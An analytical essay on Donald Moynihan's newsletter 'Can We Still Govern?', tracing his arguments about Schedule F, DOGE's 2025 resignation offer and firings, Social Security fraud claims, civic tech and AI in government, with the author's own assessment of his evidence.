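# Donald Moynihan's newsletter "Can We Still Govern?" and its arguments in 2025

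## The newsletter and its subject before 2025

*Can We Still Govern?* is an email newsletter about how American government works. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, started it in 2021 and publishes it on Substack. Its main subject is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on staff, money, skills, data and working systems. In *A deep dive into the administrative state*, a 2022 interview on the podcast Democracy Works, Moynihan gave the example of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. After a long decline in funding, it had fewer staff, audited fewer returns and made taxpayers wait longer, while Congress kept giving it new tasks.

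Interest in the newsletter grew sharply after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The ideas in that year's posts are older, and most come from two lines of academic work.

### Moynihan's research

Moynihan earned a doctorate at Syracuse University and taught at Texas A&M before moving to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he directed the La Follette School of Public Affairs. The Daily Cardinal (2018), a student newspaper there, reported that he was leaving for Georgetown University after 13 years. His wife and frequent co-author, Pamela Herd, a sociologist at Wisconsin, also moved to Georgetown. In 2024 Moynihan announced that he would join the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy that fall.

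With Herd, Moynihan developed the idea of administrative burden, the costs people bear when they deal with government. They divide these into learning costs (finding out that a program exists and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents, waiting and fees) and psychological costs (stress, frustration or fear). Arkansas created what he calls an extreme example when it required people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, to show that they worked. He cites a study in which 95% of those who lost coverage were eligible and had only failed to document it.

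Burdens are hard to measure. Federal forms have long included an estimate of the minutes needed to fill them in, but Moynihan told the data-visualization podcast PolicyViz in 2026 that governments generally do not track how people feel about the process. He and his colleagues therefore often look at take-up, the share of eligible people who get a benefit.

Moynihan's other line of work concerns politicization, the ways political leaders increase their control over public employees through appointments, firings, threats or weaker job protection. It too predates the newsletter. In July 2020 GovExec Daily (2020), a podcast on the federal government, interviewed him about a paper on Trump's attacks on the "deep state". State capacity connects the two subjects. An agency that loses experienced people has less capacity, and in Moynihan's account it then tends to push more of the work onto the public.

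### Launch and format

Moynihan traces the newsletter to Joe Manchin, then a Democratic senator for West Virginia. Earlier in 2021, Congress had temporarily enlarged the child tax credit, a payment to parents, and had opened the full amount to families with very low incomes. Leonhardt (2021) reported in *Manchin may pose a threat to getting child tax credits extended* that Manchin said on Sunday, September 12, that he wanted restrictions such as work or education requirements. Moynihan and Herd wrote an opinion piece against the idea. By his later account, the large newspapers turned it down after some days, and he decided he could publish it himself. The Hill, a Washington political outlet, also printed it, and the newsletter's first post reproduces that version. No exact launch date is on record, but the post answers Manchin's September remarks, and Moynihan (2022) called 2022 the newsletter's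 first full year in *The best of "Can We Still Govern?" from 2022*, which places the launch in the last months of 2021.

In that first post, *Save the Child Tax Credit from Administrative Burdens*, Moynihan promised to link politics, policy and administration, the last of which "almost no-one writes about". He argued that the enlarged credit reached 94% of children in eligible families because the IRS enrolled them automatically from tax data, while the earned income tax credit, which requires work, reached about four in five of those eligible. Requiring proof of work or study, he argued, would lose people at each step, the poorest first. He cited a preliminary calculation by the Jain Family Institute, a research group, that work requirements would shrink the credit's cut in child poverty from 40% to 8%. That figure presumably combines families the new rule would exclude with eligible families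 who would fail to prove they qualified. Only the second group's losses are strictly due to administrative burden, so the figure is better evidence against work requirements as a whole than for his argument about paperwork.

He also offered a reason why politicians like such requirements. In an experiment he ran with Martin Baekgaard and Mette Kjærgaard Thomsen, policymakers were more willing to support work requirements after reading about a single client who seemed undeserving.

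On the newsletter's "About" page, Moynihan asks whether modern states, especially the American one, can "still govern amidst an increasingly fractured public and anti-democratic tendencies". Readers can choose whether to pay. Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed 167 issues around the end of 2024, all of them free, or roughly one a week since the launch.

The newsletter covers a wide range of subjects. The most-read posts of 2022 included one on an appointee in Wisconsin who refused to leave office when his term ended, one on comparisons between American and European abortion law, and one exposing a fake news story about a school. Moynihan's own favorites that year included posts on the *Star Wars* series *Andor*, as a study of bureaucracy under a totalitarian state, and on a trip through Italy. In two posts on student loan forgiveness, he first warned of problems with how the Department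 of Education was handling it, then praised the simple process that the Biden administration eventually released.

Other people also write for the newsletter. Herd has done so from early on, and Reletter also lists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University; Don Kettl, a former dean of public policy at the University of Maryland; and Michele Evermore, who had worked on unemployment insurance at the Labor Department. Moynihan told PolicyViz that guest authors save him some work and keep subscribers from hearing the same voice every week. He often asks scholars to summarize a new article or book for general readers, and by 2026 he was getting an unsolicited pitch about every two weeks. Jonathan Schwabish, the economist who interviewed him for PolicyViz, became a guest author in May 2026.

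The newsletter has one editor and no peer review, and Moynihan does not pretend otherwise. He regards the posts as public service, and he once sat on a tenure committee that had no way to value a candidate's online writing. But several of the posts on politicization are based on peer-reviewed work, including his article "Public Management for Populists" (*Public Administration Review*, 2022).

### The civil service and Schedule F

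Career civil servants and political appointees staff the executive branch. Agencies hire the roughly 2.1 million civil servants on merit and can dismiss them only for cause, such as poor performance or breaking rules. The president chooses political appointees, who normally leave when that president does. There are about 4,000 appointee posts, up from about 3,000 in the early 1990s, and Moynihan points out that this is already a large number by the standards of rich countries.

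The dispute that led to Trump's first impeachment is an example of both. Russ Vought, an appointee, ran the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, when the White House held back aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. Career officials at OMB and the Defense Department warned that this was illegal, and some later gave evidence to Congress. Trump had several of them moved or blocked their promotion, but their job protection made it hard for him to go further.

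Schedule F was a way around that protection. The letter F follows Schedules A to E, five older lists of federal jobs outside the ordinary hiring rules. Trump signed the executive order creating Schedule F on October 21, 2020, and Joe Biden rescinded it on January 22, 2021 (Richardson, 2022). Trump restored it by a new order as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, renamed Schedule Policy/Career, and a 2026 rule put that order into effect.

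The order relied on a power that Congress has given presidents to make exceptions to those rules. It required each agency to identify career posts of a confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character. Those posts then moved to the new schedule along with the people in them, whether or not they agreed. Ordinarily, a tenured employee facing dismissal gets advance notice, a chance to reply, and an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal tribunal. The law withholds these rights from holders of policy posts. In practice, that exception had covered political appointees, but Schedule F extended it to career staff. Agencies could also fill the posts without the usual competition.

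Moynihan generally describes the order as turning career officials into political appointees. Strictly speaking, it changed the terms on which a president could remove an official. Replacing that official with a loyalist would be a further step, and how often a president would take it could only be predicted.

The number of jobs that would move to Schedule F depended on how each agency interpreted the word "policy". Vought proposed to reclassify 88% of the career staff at OMB. The usual estimate for the whole government is 50,000 jobs, which is under 3% of the civil service but more than twelve times the existing number of appointees. Moynihan (2023) attributes this estimate to the plan's own supporters in *The risks of Schedule F for administrative capacity and government accountability*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. He has described it elsewhere as their first step, with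 a ceiling in the hundreds of thousands.

Supporters have a democratic argument for the change. *Tales From the Swamp*, a report from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, starts from the point that voters choose the president and the president chooses senior officials. Those officials fill fewer than 3,800 of some 2.2 million civilian jobs. If other employees can resist lawful instructions and keep their jobs, the election has decided less than voters thought. Agencies removed about 0.25 percent of tenured staff in the 2020 fiscal year, and a contested case can take years. This low rate suggests that firing is difficult, though it leaves out people who resign before the process begins.

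Moynihan accepts that hiring and firing are too rigid, and he wants Congress to fix both. On accountability, he replies that civil servants also answer to Congress, the courts and the public, and that appointees seem to weaken this accountability. In the Brookings piece, he cites Abby Wood and David Lewis's finding that more politicized agencies were slower to answer requests for public records. Kenneth Lowande studied more than 24,000 requests from members of Congress to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2014, and found that agencies with more appointees were less responsive, especially to members outside the president's party. On performance, Lewis and colleagues found that federal programs under appointees scored lower than others, partly because appointees usually stay only 18 to 24 months.

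These studies bear on Schedule F less directly than Moynihan implies. They compare agencies and managers under fairly normal presidents, and the appointees in them mostly came from outside. Losing job protection doesn't change what an experienced official knows, so the damage would have to come through replacement, departures or fear. Moynihan's evidence for such damage is from OMB, where a score for staff engagement fell from 76% to 55% in the last year of Trump's first term. But Trump issued the order in late October of that year, so much of the fall probably had other causes.

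### What Moynihan expected of a second Trump term

One of the earliest posts, *You Should Be More Worried About Politicization of the Career Public Service*, treated Schedule F as a plan for the future. Moynihan thought it "very possible" that some version would return, and he called a competitive authoritarian regime, one that holds elections but tilts them in its own favor, "quite likely in the near future". Few people were listening, and he has since described these warnings as Cassandra-like.

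In July 2022, Axios (2022) reported that Trump's allies were preparing to purge potentially thousands of civil servants. Moynihan responded with a primer, *What you need to know about Schedule F*, made up largely of extracts from his earlier writing. He predicted that Trump would first seek control of the justice and national security agencies, and that he would withhold federal aid from opponents and encourage investigations of them. He expected loyalists with little relevant experience to be in charge, which he described as "the lawless leading the incompetent". In December, after the Senate had failed to pass language blocking Schedule F, he wrote that a Republican president elected in 2024 would likely use it.

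He returned to the theme in 2023, with a post on what he called the authoritarian roadmap and another on there being too many appointees. In an interview from about that time, he said that Trump's circle had learned from the first term and that he did not think the institutions would "hold in the same way". Public Notice, a political newsletter, reprinted the interview after the 2024 election.

In autumn 2024 the newsletter carried "The Toxic Men Who Want to Control Federal Employees". Its subtitle named Paul Dans, who had led Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a Republican administration; John McEntee, Trump's former head of personnel; and Kevin Roberts, Heritage's president. Moynihan published his fullest forecast of that season elsewhere, in The UnPopulist, a month before the election. In "Trump's Schedule F Will Create a Civil Service that Serves His Whim", he wrote that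 a Biden rule meant to obstruct Schedule F would not last, since Trump could replace it within months and would probably win in court. He also expected that Trump might not need to fire many people, because the threat would frighten the rest and plenty would leave voluntarily. One reader commented that Moynihan had passed over the real problem, the existing system's own lack of accountability.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) soon became a means of bringing about the forecast departures. Trump created it in January 2025 as a White House initiative, not a cabinet department, and the businessman Elon Musk became its public face. Before DOGE was created, Musk and his then co-leader Vivek Ramaswamy had told readers of *The Wall Street Journal* that forcing all federal employees back to the office would bring "a wave of voluntary terminations that we welcome", according to the Ford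 School of Public Policy's account of Moynihan's writing on DOGE. Trump later ordered an end to remote work.

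## January to March 2025: resignations, firings and political control

*Fake Jobs and Fake Facts*, which Moynihan published between the 2024 election and the inauguration, warned about the people who would run DOGE, which did not yet exist. It opens with a federal employee who worked on helping farms withstand extreme weather. Musk had said her job was fake and promoted an anonymous message calling for her to be fired. About 33 million people saw his post, and she made her social media accounts private after his followers harassed her. Moynihan guessed that Musk had seen "diversification" in her job title and mistaken it for "diversity". He wrote that such a mix of ignorance and certainty is generally bad for democracies and a "disaster" in the people who govern them.

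Most of the post is about law. In their *Wall Street Journal* article, Musk and Ramaswamy had proposed to cut government without new legislation. Trump would stop enforcing regulations that, in their view, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision had undermined. He would also cut staff at least in proportion and withhold money that Congress had appropriated (impoundment). Moynihan consulted specialists in administrative law and replied that *Loper Bright* lets courts, not agencies, settle what an ambiguous statute means, but does not overturn earlier rulings. To repeal a regulation, an agency still has to give notice, take comments and explain its reasons. The number of regulations an agency produces also has little to do with the number of people it employs. Congress restricted impoundment in 1974, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1975. Moynihan acknowledged that the present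 Court might rule differently.

*Elon Musk Has a Point About Government Efficiency*, an article from the same period, quotes Moynihan as saying that efficiency commissions usually bring famous people together to make recommendations "and nothing happens". He thought that might be the best available outcome, given the outlook of Musk and Ramaswamy. He also expected DOGE to stay outside government, as an unofficial group passing ideas to the White House and Congress. Instead, Trump put DOGE inside the White House and its staff were soon working in the agencies, which was worse by Moynihan's own standards.

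### The resignation offer

In late January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed almost every federal employee an offer headed "Fork in the Road". Anyone who agreed by February 6 to resign would keep full pay and benefits until September 30 and would not have to come to the office. OPM added that, except in rare cases, they would not have to work during that time.

In *Compelling Mass Civil Servant Resignations Will Create Chaos*, Moynihan told employees to read the fine print. OPM's draft resignation letter committed them to leaving, but their agency could decide whether to lighten their work or put them on paid leave. They would remain federal employees until September, so they might need permission to take another job. The legal basis also looked weak. The law caps buyouts at $25,000, much less than seven months' pay for most staff, and OPM's "deferred resignation" is not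 a legal category. Agencies are not supposed to keep anyone on administrative leave for more than ten days a year. The Office of Management and Budget had not confirmed that it would honor the offer, and Congress had funded the government only until March 14. Moynihan asked journalists to stop calling the offer a buyout because employees carried all the risk.

Musk had made Twitter's staff a similar offer after he bought the company, using the same "fork in the road" metaphor, and one of his former employees was now OPM's chief of staff. Moynihan thought Twitter had become worse after Musk cut most of its workforce, though Musk's admirers point out that it kept running. Moynihan also noted that Musk had asked some of the people who left to come back. In any case, dissatisfied users can leave Twitter, as Moynihan had, but nobody can easily opt out of the government.

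Moynihan worried most about who would accept the offer. OPM made no serious effort to separate strong performers from weak ones, so the gaps in each agency would depend on who happened to leave. He expected the most skilled employees to go, presumably because they could most easily find other work. But the offer would also attract employees close to retirement and those who expected to be dismissed anyway, some of them with good reason. Moynihan had no data on which effect would be larger. His worry about particular units is easier to defend, because if most of a small specialist team leaves, the average quality of those leaving hardly matters.

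Moynihan cited two precedents for lasting damage. In Trump's first term, the Agriculture Department relocated some of its units, and so many people left that little got done for two or three years. The units returned to their old size, partly by hiring former employees as contractors, but did not recover their expertise. Their budget is now higher than before. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration used buyouts to shrink the workforce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four of the six agencies it examined had rehired former employees as contractors. It advised agencies to use buyouts to eliminate particular positions for a stated purpose, but Moynihan saw no such planning in 2025.

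### The February firings

About 75,000 people accepted the offer. DOGE then turned to probationary employees, who have not yet earned full job protection and make up about 10% of the civilian workforce. Most are in their first year, but some are experienced employees who recently changed positions. In a mid-February post, Moynihan presented the firings as a series of lessons in how not to manage. He made a similar case in *The Atlantic* that month.

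His first example was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. He reported that DOGE had fired about 300 people there, one in five of the federal staff. Managers had 200 characters to explain why each job mattered, and Trump officials rejected most of their explanations. Some of those fired had overseen and inspected the contractors who build the weapons. After members of Congress protested, the administration reversed the firings, but it had already shut the employees out of their email and had no other contact details for them. One employee it did reach planned to return only until they found another job.

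Other agencies made similar mistakes. The Agriculture Department had to call back staff who were monitoring bird flu. The Small Business Administration fired some employees, told them they had been fired in error, and then fired them again. Many dismissal letters cited poor performance, including one to a new hire who had not yet worked a day. At the nuclear agency, personnel officials resigned, frustrated that they had to give employees a reason they knew was false.

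Moynihan treated the IRS as the test of whether DOGE sincerely wanted to improve the government's finances. He uses an estimate that each extra dollar spent on tax enforcement brings in $5 to $9, so anyone with that goal would protect the agency. Instead, the IRS had to lay off thousands of recently hired workers in the middle of tax season, and Moynihan concluded that "breaking government is the point."

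That conclusion is hard to reconcile with much of the same post, where Moynihan says DOGE fires people because it has no idea what they do. Ignorance explains the nuclear firings, and their quick reversal, better than a wish to break things. The IRS layoffs fit his conclusion better because the value of collecting taxes is well known, though he does not show how many of the laid-off workers did enforcement.

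Moynihan expected worse because Trump had told agencies to prepare reductions in force, the formal layoff procedure, which can also remove employees with full job protections. Agencies could hire only one person for every four who left, and DOGE would have to approve each hire. On February 14 *The Washington Post* published his view that the administration was claiming "clearly illegal" powers to fire civil servants, block spending and close agencies, according to the Ford School's *Moynihan claims Trump's efforts to dismantle civil service are illegal* (2025). The courts gave his view of the firings some early support. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025) recounts that a judge ordered agencies to reinstate about 24,000 probationary employees and that appeals followed.

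### What staff cuts could save

Moynihan wrote in the February post that cutting one in four federal employees would reduce federal spending by 1%. He gave no source, but the figure follows from two numbers in his January post, a federal payroll of about $270 billion and a budget of $6.7 trillion (which he mistakenly wrote as "billion"). A quarter of the payroll is $67.5 billion, or 1.0% of the budget, and dismissing every employee would save 4%.

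The White House had claimed that downsizing would save $100 billion. Saving that much on pay would require agencies to cut their payroll by 37%. If the 75,000 people who took the resignation offer earned average pay, their combined pay was just under $10 billion a year, or about 0.14% of the budget.

Even these figures are probably too high, because they don't account for any replacement staff or contractors that agencies hire. A reader made this point in a comment on *DOGE is a Farce*, an Outside the Beltway blog post that quoted Moynihan's line. If the staff who leave are tax auditors, the government may lose money.

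Firing federal employees is a poor way to reduce the deficit because it saves little. This matters less for DOGE's other plans, since Musk and Ramaswamy also wanted to cut grants and programs, which cost far more than the staff who run them. The small saving is also not evidence of a motive, because someone who wants a smaller government might cut staff whatever the effect on the budget. Moynihan therefore needed other evidence for calling DOGE "a political control project", and his academic work on Trump's presidency supplies some of it.

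### The personalist presidency

Just after the 2024 election, Moynihan gave the presidential address to the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, a scholarly society. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published the full version. Early in Trump's second term, Moynihan published a shorter version in his newsletter, titled *The Personalist Presidency*.

He argues that from about the 1970s, presidents of both parties controlled the agencies by concentrating policy expertise in the White House and using appointees to manage agencies, especially those that did not share their views. They wanted loyalty to their policies but also enough competence to carry them out, and they left career staff's basic protections in place. He says Trump has ended this arrangement in three ways.

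**Loyalty above competence.** Moynihan borrows "personalist" from research on other countries, where it describes a political movement built around loyalty to one leader. Trump's staff asked job candidates whether he had won the 2020 election and what they thought of the January 6, 2021 attack on Congress. Lawyers who had represented him privately took the top two positions at the Justice Department. Agencies lose capacity when their leaders lack relevant experience. They also lose it through neglect, because a leader with authoritarian tendencies and legal troubles will care more about controlling the military, security and legal agencies than about improving public services. Moynihan focuses particularly on general counsels, the lawyers who tell an agency what it may legally do. If they approve whatever the president wants, opponents have to rely on lawsuits, which are slow and expensive.

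American politicians have long campaigned against Washington, but Trump and his allies also threaten individual officials, and their supporters add more threats on social media. Vought said he wanted bureaucrats "to be traumatically affected". Moynihan regards this as a method of control. Frightened officials raise fewer objections, and some resign, so the administration doesn't have to fire them. One employee whom Musk had singled out described colleagues quitting before Trump took office. An agency loses the skills of those who leave, and those who stay are less likely to warn their superiors of a mistake.

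Schedule F weakens officials' job protection, which gives the president formal power to act on the threats. Officials whom the president can fire at will are less likely to report wrongdoing the way career staff did over the aid to Ukraine. Changes of president would also do more damage. The turnover of appointees already disrupts agencies, and a new president might also push out tens of thousands of reclassified officials if they seemed loyal to the last one.

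This account explains some things that a search for savings does not, such as Trump's removal of inspectors general, whose job is to find waste and abuse inside agencies. Moynihan describes plausible ways for agencies to lose capacity and gives a few cases, but he does not measure the loss. He was also "still not sure how to consider DOGE", which is much more cautious than his February post.

### The administration's case

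The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argued at length for Schedule Policy/Career in the rule that put it into effect, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026). Like the America First Policy Institute, OPM argues that an election decides less if officials can obstruct the winner and keep their jobs. It adds that presidents have to delegate decisions to thousands of career officials, under hundreds of thousands of legal provisions, and cannot check each decision themselves. OPM quotes James Madison on the "chain of dependence" that should run from the lowest officers to the president, and from the president to the community. It also repeats the complaint that supervisors struggle to remove poor performers.

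OPM also denies that strong job protection was part of the original merit system. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive examinations and barred officials from firing employees for refusing to do political work, but otherwise let officials fire them at will. In 1912 Congress began requiring a reason and written notice for dismissals. Employees could not appeal until 1944, when Congress gave that right to veterans. Congress later extended it to others, but the 1978 law underlying the present system excluded policy posts in the excepted service, the part of the government outside ordinary competitive hiring.

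The history shows that appeals against firing do not date from 1883, but the reformers of that time had a reason for leaving employees unprotected. They thought a president would gain little by firing people if examinations prevented him from giving the jobs to his supporters. Hiring rules therefore matter a great deal. The 2020 order let agencies fill the posts without the usual competition. The 2026 rule is milder in this respect, because agencies will still hire competitively for posts they used to fill that way. The Office of Personnel Management insists in *Schedule Policy/Career*, its guide to the new category, that these "are not political appointments". Moynihan's description of Schedule F as turning civil servants into appointees fits the 2020 order better.

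Moynihan's worry about fear still applies after the change. OPM wants agencies to be able to remove anyone who intentionally subverts a presidential directive. If an official says a directive is illegal, the superior who gave it may see that as subversion. Under the rule, the official cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and has to rely on the agency's own policies against improper dismissal. By Moynihan's account, presidents of both parties managed the agencies for decades without this power, which counts against the claim that they need it. Where supervisors do struggle to remove poor performers, the problem is not confined to policy posts.

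OPM received 40,500 comments on its proposal and classed 94% as opposed and 5% as supportive. People who comment on federal rules are self-selected, so these figures are weak evidence of public opinion.

### Departures, savings and the 2026 rule

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 federal employees had left that year and that agencies had hired about 68,000. At average pay, the net reduction amounts to roughly $30 billion a year, or less than half of one percent of federal spending.

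DOGE claimed much larger savings. Musk left in May 2025, and DOGE's temporary organization reached its scheduled end on July 4, 2026. By then its website listed $215 billion in savings from canceled grants, office leases, software licenses and other cuts. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reports that others dispute the figure and that DOGE's published receipts do not fully document it. Even if accurate, it is about 3% of one year's budget. DOGE had first aimed for $2 trillion and later for $1 trillion. Dismissing the entire civilian workforce would have saved less than a seventh of the $2 trillion target in a year.

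Some writers on the right reached similar conclusions. Boehm's *Why DOGE Mattered* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, conceded that DOGE had not meaningfully cut spending or the size of government, but credited it with showing politicians that they need not be afraid to try. *What DOGE's failure says about Trump's second term*, in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, was harsher, arguing that DOGE had fired thousands of people at random without considering how agencies would function. Moynihan had made much the same complaint about the resignation offer before the firings began.

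Schedule Policy/Career outlasted DOGE, and the rule took effect on March 9, 2026. It gives the president, rather than OPM, the power to move posts into the new category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, which also covers the legal challenges. The rule was expected to affect 50,000 employees, according to the Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). On June 3 Trump moved about 8,000, and agencies had one week to reclassify them (Wagner, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, 2026). Roughly 97% of the posts were at GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, or higher, according to the Latin Times' *Trump Signs Order Making It Easier to Fire 8,000 Senior Federal Workers* (2026).

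That is about twice the number of existing political appointees, but a sixth of the official estimate and well short of the tens or even hundreds of thousands that Moynihan had thought possible. Trump can still add more. It is hard to tell exactly which jobs he has moved, because the administration has published little about them. In July, more than 50 Democratic lawmakers demanded better records (Wagner, 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*).

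Moynihan had also forecast a larger class of appointees. The reclassified staff do not count as appointees if one accepts OPM's definition, but in October 2026 a good-government group found that the administration had been hiring political appointees under another category, Schedule G (Newhouse 2026, *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*). OPM has not set up the category in regulation. It replied that Trump had created Schedule G by executive order and that OPM had issued guidance on how to use it.

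## April to December 2025: Social Security, technology and AI

In spring 2025 the newsletter shifted its focus from the people leaving government to the people who depend on it. In April it published *As Savings Disappear, Social Security is Also Under Threat*, about the agency that pays monthly benefits to 73 million people, most of them retired. Herd and Moynihan probably wrote the post together, since it mentions "our book" on administrative burdens, which they co-wrote. The post argues that Trump could undermine Social Security by making benefits harder to get, without cutting them, and that false claims of fraud gave him a pretext.

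### How a fraud figure became a burden

On March 18 the Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer use the phone for anything that required proof of identity, such as applying for benefits, changing bank details or fixing a missed payment. They would have to use the website or visit an office. Musk told a rally in Wisconsin that 40% of calls to the agency were fraudulent, and Vice President JD Vance repeated the claim on television.

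The agency had actually said that about 40% of direct deposit fraud, in which someone diverts a person's benefits to another bank account, came through phone calls. That figure doesn't measure how many calls were fraudulent. To show how little money was involved, the post cites a *New York Times* calculation that direct deposit fraud by phone cost roughly $40 million a year, under 0.003% of the approximately $1.5 trillion the agency paid out. Brookings' *DOGE is disrupting Social Security* (2025) reports the acting commissioner's figure of $100 million for all direct deposit fraud, which is consistent with that estimate because 40% of it is $40 million.

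The post points out that nobody has estimated what share of calls are fraudulent, but a rough calculation is possible. At the average retirement benefit of $1,975 a month, $40 million is about 20,000 stolen payments. The agency receives 50 to 60 million calls a year, or 2,500 to 3,000 for every stolen payment. Some fraudulent calls fail, so the true share is higher than this. But for Musk to be right, criminals would have to make at least 20 million calls a year.

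The post puts payment errors at 0.3% of benefits after corrections, or about $4.5 billion a year, more than 100 times the amount of phone fraud. If the administration wanted to reduce losses, ordinary errors were a much bigger target, and the agency needs trained staff to find and correct them.

The new rule would have increased the staff's workload. The agency expected 14% more office visits, while 2,500 field office employees were taking buyouts that month. Its staffing was already at a 50-year low before DOGE arrived. The post cites a study of earlier office closures, which found that the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16% as the remaining offices became overcrowded. The drop was largest among people with low incomes and little education. In Herd and Moynihan's terms, the trip to an office is a compliance cost, which the government was imposing because of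 a misread statistic.

The post originally said that the phone change went ahead, but it was later corrected to note that the administration had dropped the plan after public objections. The harm that the post predicted from the change therefore could not occur. The post also cites service restrictions that did take effect in Maine. Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner, admitted imposing them because he was angry with the state's governor over a dispute with Trump. He ended electronic death reporting there even though he wrote in an email that "improper payments will go up", which suggests that preventing fraud was not his main concern. He later reversed the decision and said he had "screwed up".

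The post's claim that the administration was preparing to "kill Social Security" is less convincing. The retreat on phone services suggests that the White House feared voters. Brookings also recounts that the White House told Dudek he was out of line when he threatened to close the agency after a judge barred DOGE from its database.

### What DOGE could have learned from civic tech

DOGE did get some extra fraud checks added to phone calls. Moynihan gave the results in *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, which he wrote around the end of May 2025, as Musk was leaving. The checks found two probably fraudulent calls out of 110,000, while Musk's figure would have implied 44,000. Checks can miss or deter fraud, but neither effect could plausibly explain a gap that large. Moynihan says the checks also slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%, though the loss of staff may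 have contributed.

An unnamed former senior official at the agency said that employees knew there was no fraud but feared losing their jobs if they told DOGE. This is only one person's account, but it closely fits Moynihan's earlier argument about fear, and in this case the mistake did measurable harm.

The post begins with Sahil Lavingia, the founder of the startup Gumroad, who had joined DOGE's team at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Lavingia told an interviewer that his colleagues loved their jobs and that the government "works". He found too many meetings and too few decisions, but fewer "easy wins" than he had hoped. DOGE fired him soon after the interview appeared. Moynihan thought any student of government could have told Lavingia this, but credited him for admitting he had been wrong. He also took the firing as a sign that DOGE did not want to learn.

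Moynihan mainly complains that DOGE ignored people who had already tried to achieve its stated goals. Civic tech is the movement of engineers and designers who joined government to improve its digital services, chiefly through the US Digital Service and 18F, both founded in 2014. Before DOGE existed, Moynihan had interviewed leaders of the movement for a working paper. DOGE took over the Digital Service as its base in the White House, and the administration closed 18F. In a report critical of DOGE, House Oversight Democrats quote Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the Digital Service, as saying that DOGE had fired some of the people most skilled at making government efficient. One of those fired had looked after the security of the website veterans use for their benefits and medical records.

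According to Moynihan's interviewees, the movement first had to give up its faith in transparency. Early civic technologists believed that if they published government data and code, outsiders would build useful tools and other cities would reuse them. This mostly failed, because public employees wanted tools that worked within their rules and systems, and someone who would stay to maintain them. So the technologists took government jobs. Lavingia repeated the first stage by publishing his code from the veterans' department, apparently without knowing that 18F had pioneered open-source work in the federal government. One of his programs used OpenAI's models to search agency communications for mentions of pronouns, chief diversity officers and the World Health Organization, a task that was no more worthwhile because the code was public.

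They also learned that working in government is a skill in itself. Before good programmers could fix problems that career staff had worked on for decades, they had to learn the policy, find out why a process existed and win over the people who ran it. Moynihan doubted that anyone could do this in the few months that most DOGE staff would stay.

Moynihan thinks the two groups differed most in how they treated legal limits. Both thought government had too many. Civic technologists complained about the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal data, but looked for ways to work within it, while DOGE, he writes, acted as if the law did not exist. DOGE also ignored the chain of command. Musk tried to choose the acting head of the IRS, which Moynihan says would have been unthinkable for the Digital Service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had protected certain life-saving programs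 at USAID, the foreign aid agency, but DOGE staff went into the payment system and blocked their payments one by one.

Moynihan admits that he is generalizing about two broad movements. He also quotes Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the Digital Service, whose view complicates his argument. Dickerson found DOGE's experience "remarkably" close to his own and blamed the government's hiring and purchasing systems. He added that career staff often fail to remove even the obstacles within their control. Civic tech did not solve those problems in ten years. Moynihan shows that civic tech understood government better than DOGE did, but he does not measure how much it achieved.

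### Moynihan's arguments about AI

AI was a minor strand of the newsletter in 2025. Moynihan's main arguments about AI are short passages in posts about something else.

In the February post on the firings, in a passage quoted by Outside the Beltway, he mocked the idea that DOGE would fire everyone and then find better ways to do the work with "AI and such". He wrote that there was "no second act where it gets better", because DOGE had no plan. Lavingia's interview suggests that at least some people in DOGE had an idea of what would come next. Lavingia had expected many employees to accept the resignation offer, after which "we'd just basically use software to plug holes". But too few left for that to happen, and this expectation was far from a plan for any particular agency.

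The joke about AI has aged badly, because AI systems can now do much more office work and programming than they could in February 2025. The complaint about planning does not depend on what AI can do, since even a very good system needs usable data and someone who knows what the departed employee did. Moynihan's example was the IRS, which now has a plan for its paperwork. Fortune (2026) reports that paper returns make up 6% of the total but 72% of processing costs, and that the agency intends to cut its spending on paper from $450 million to under $20 million by 2029. But it has been trying to go paperless for nearly four decades. O'Donnell, a former acting commissioner who criticized DOGE's cuts, told Fortune that the agency's problems were older than DOGE and that several administrations had invested too little.

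In the May post Moynihan argued that people who believe government is hopelessly wasteful and fraudulent will build AI that takes humans out of the process. Their false beliefs will become assumptions in those systems, with results that "could be catastrophic". He did not work through an example, but the phone claim provides one. A system designed on the assumption that 40% of callers are criminals would treat millions of honest people as suspects.

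Better AI could make this problem smaller or larger. A capable model with access to the agency's records might detect that the 40% figure referred to something else, and it could flag the error without risking a job. But DOGE had also ignored its own choice to run Social Security when he told it that its fraud numbers were wrong. A more capable system used by people who reject corrections would apply their mistake faster and to more people.

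Moynihan then argues that officials ignoring the laws that limit how they use data is a bigger problem than the technology. Businesses and governments already have AI and can already combine data. He sees little point in writing new laws for people who ignore the old ones. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* explains that the Privacy Act allows agencies to share data for particular purposes, whereas DOGE reportedly wanted a single central database. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, also accuses DOGE of systematically disregarding privacy laws.

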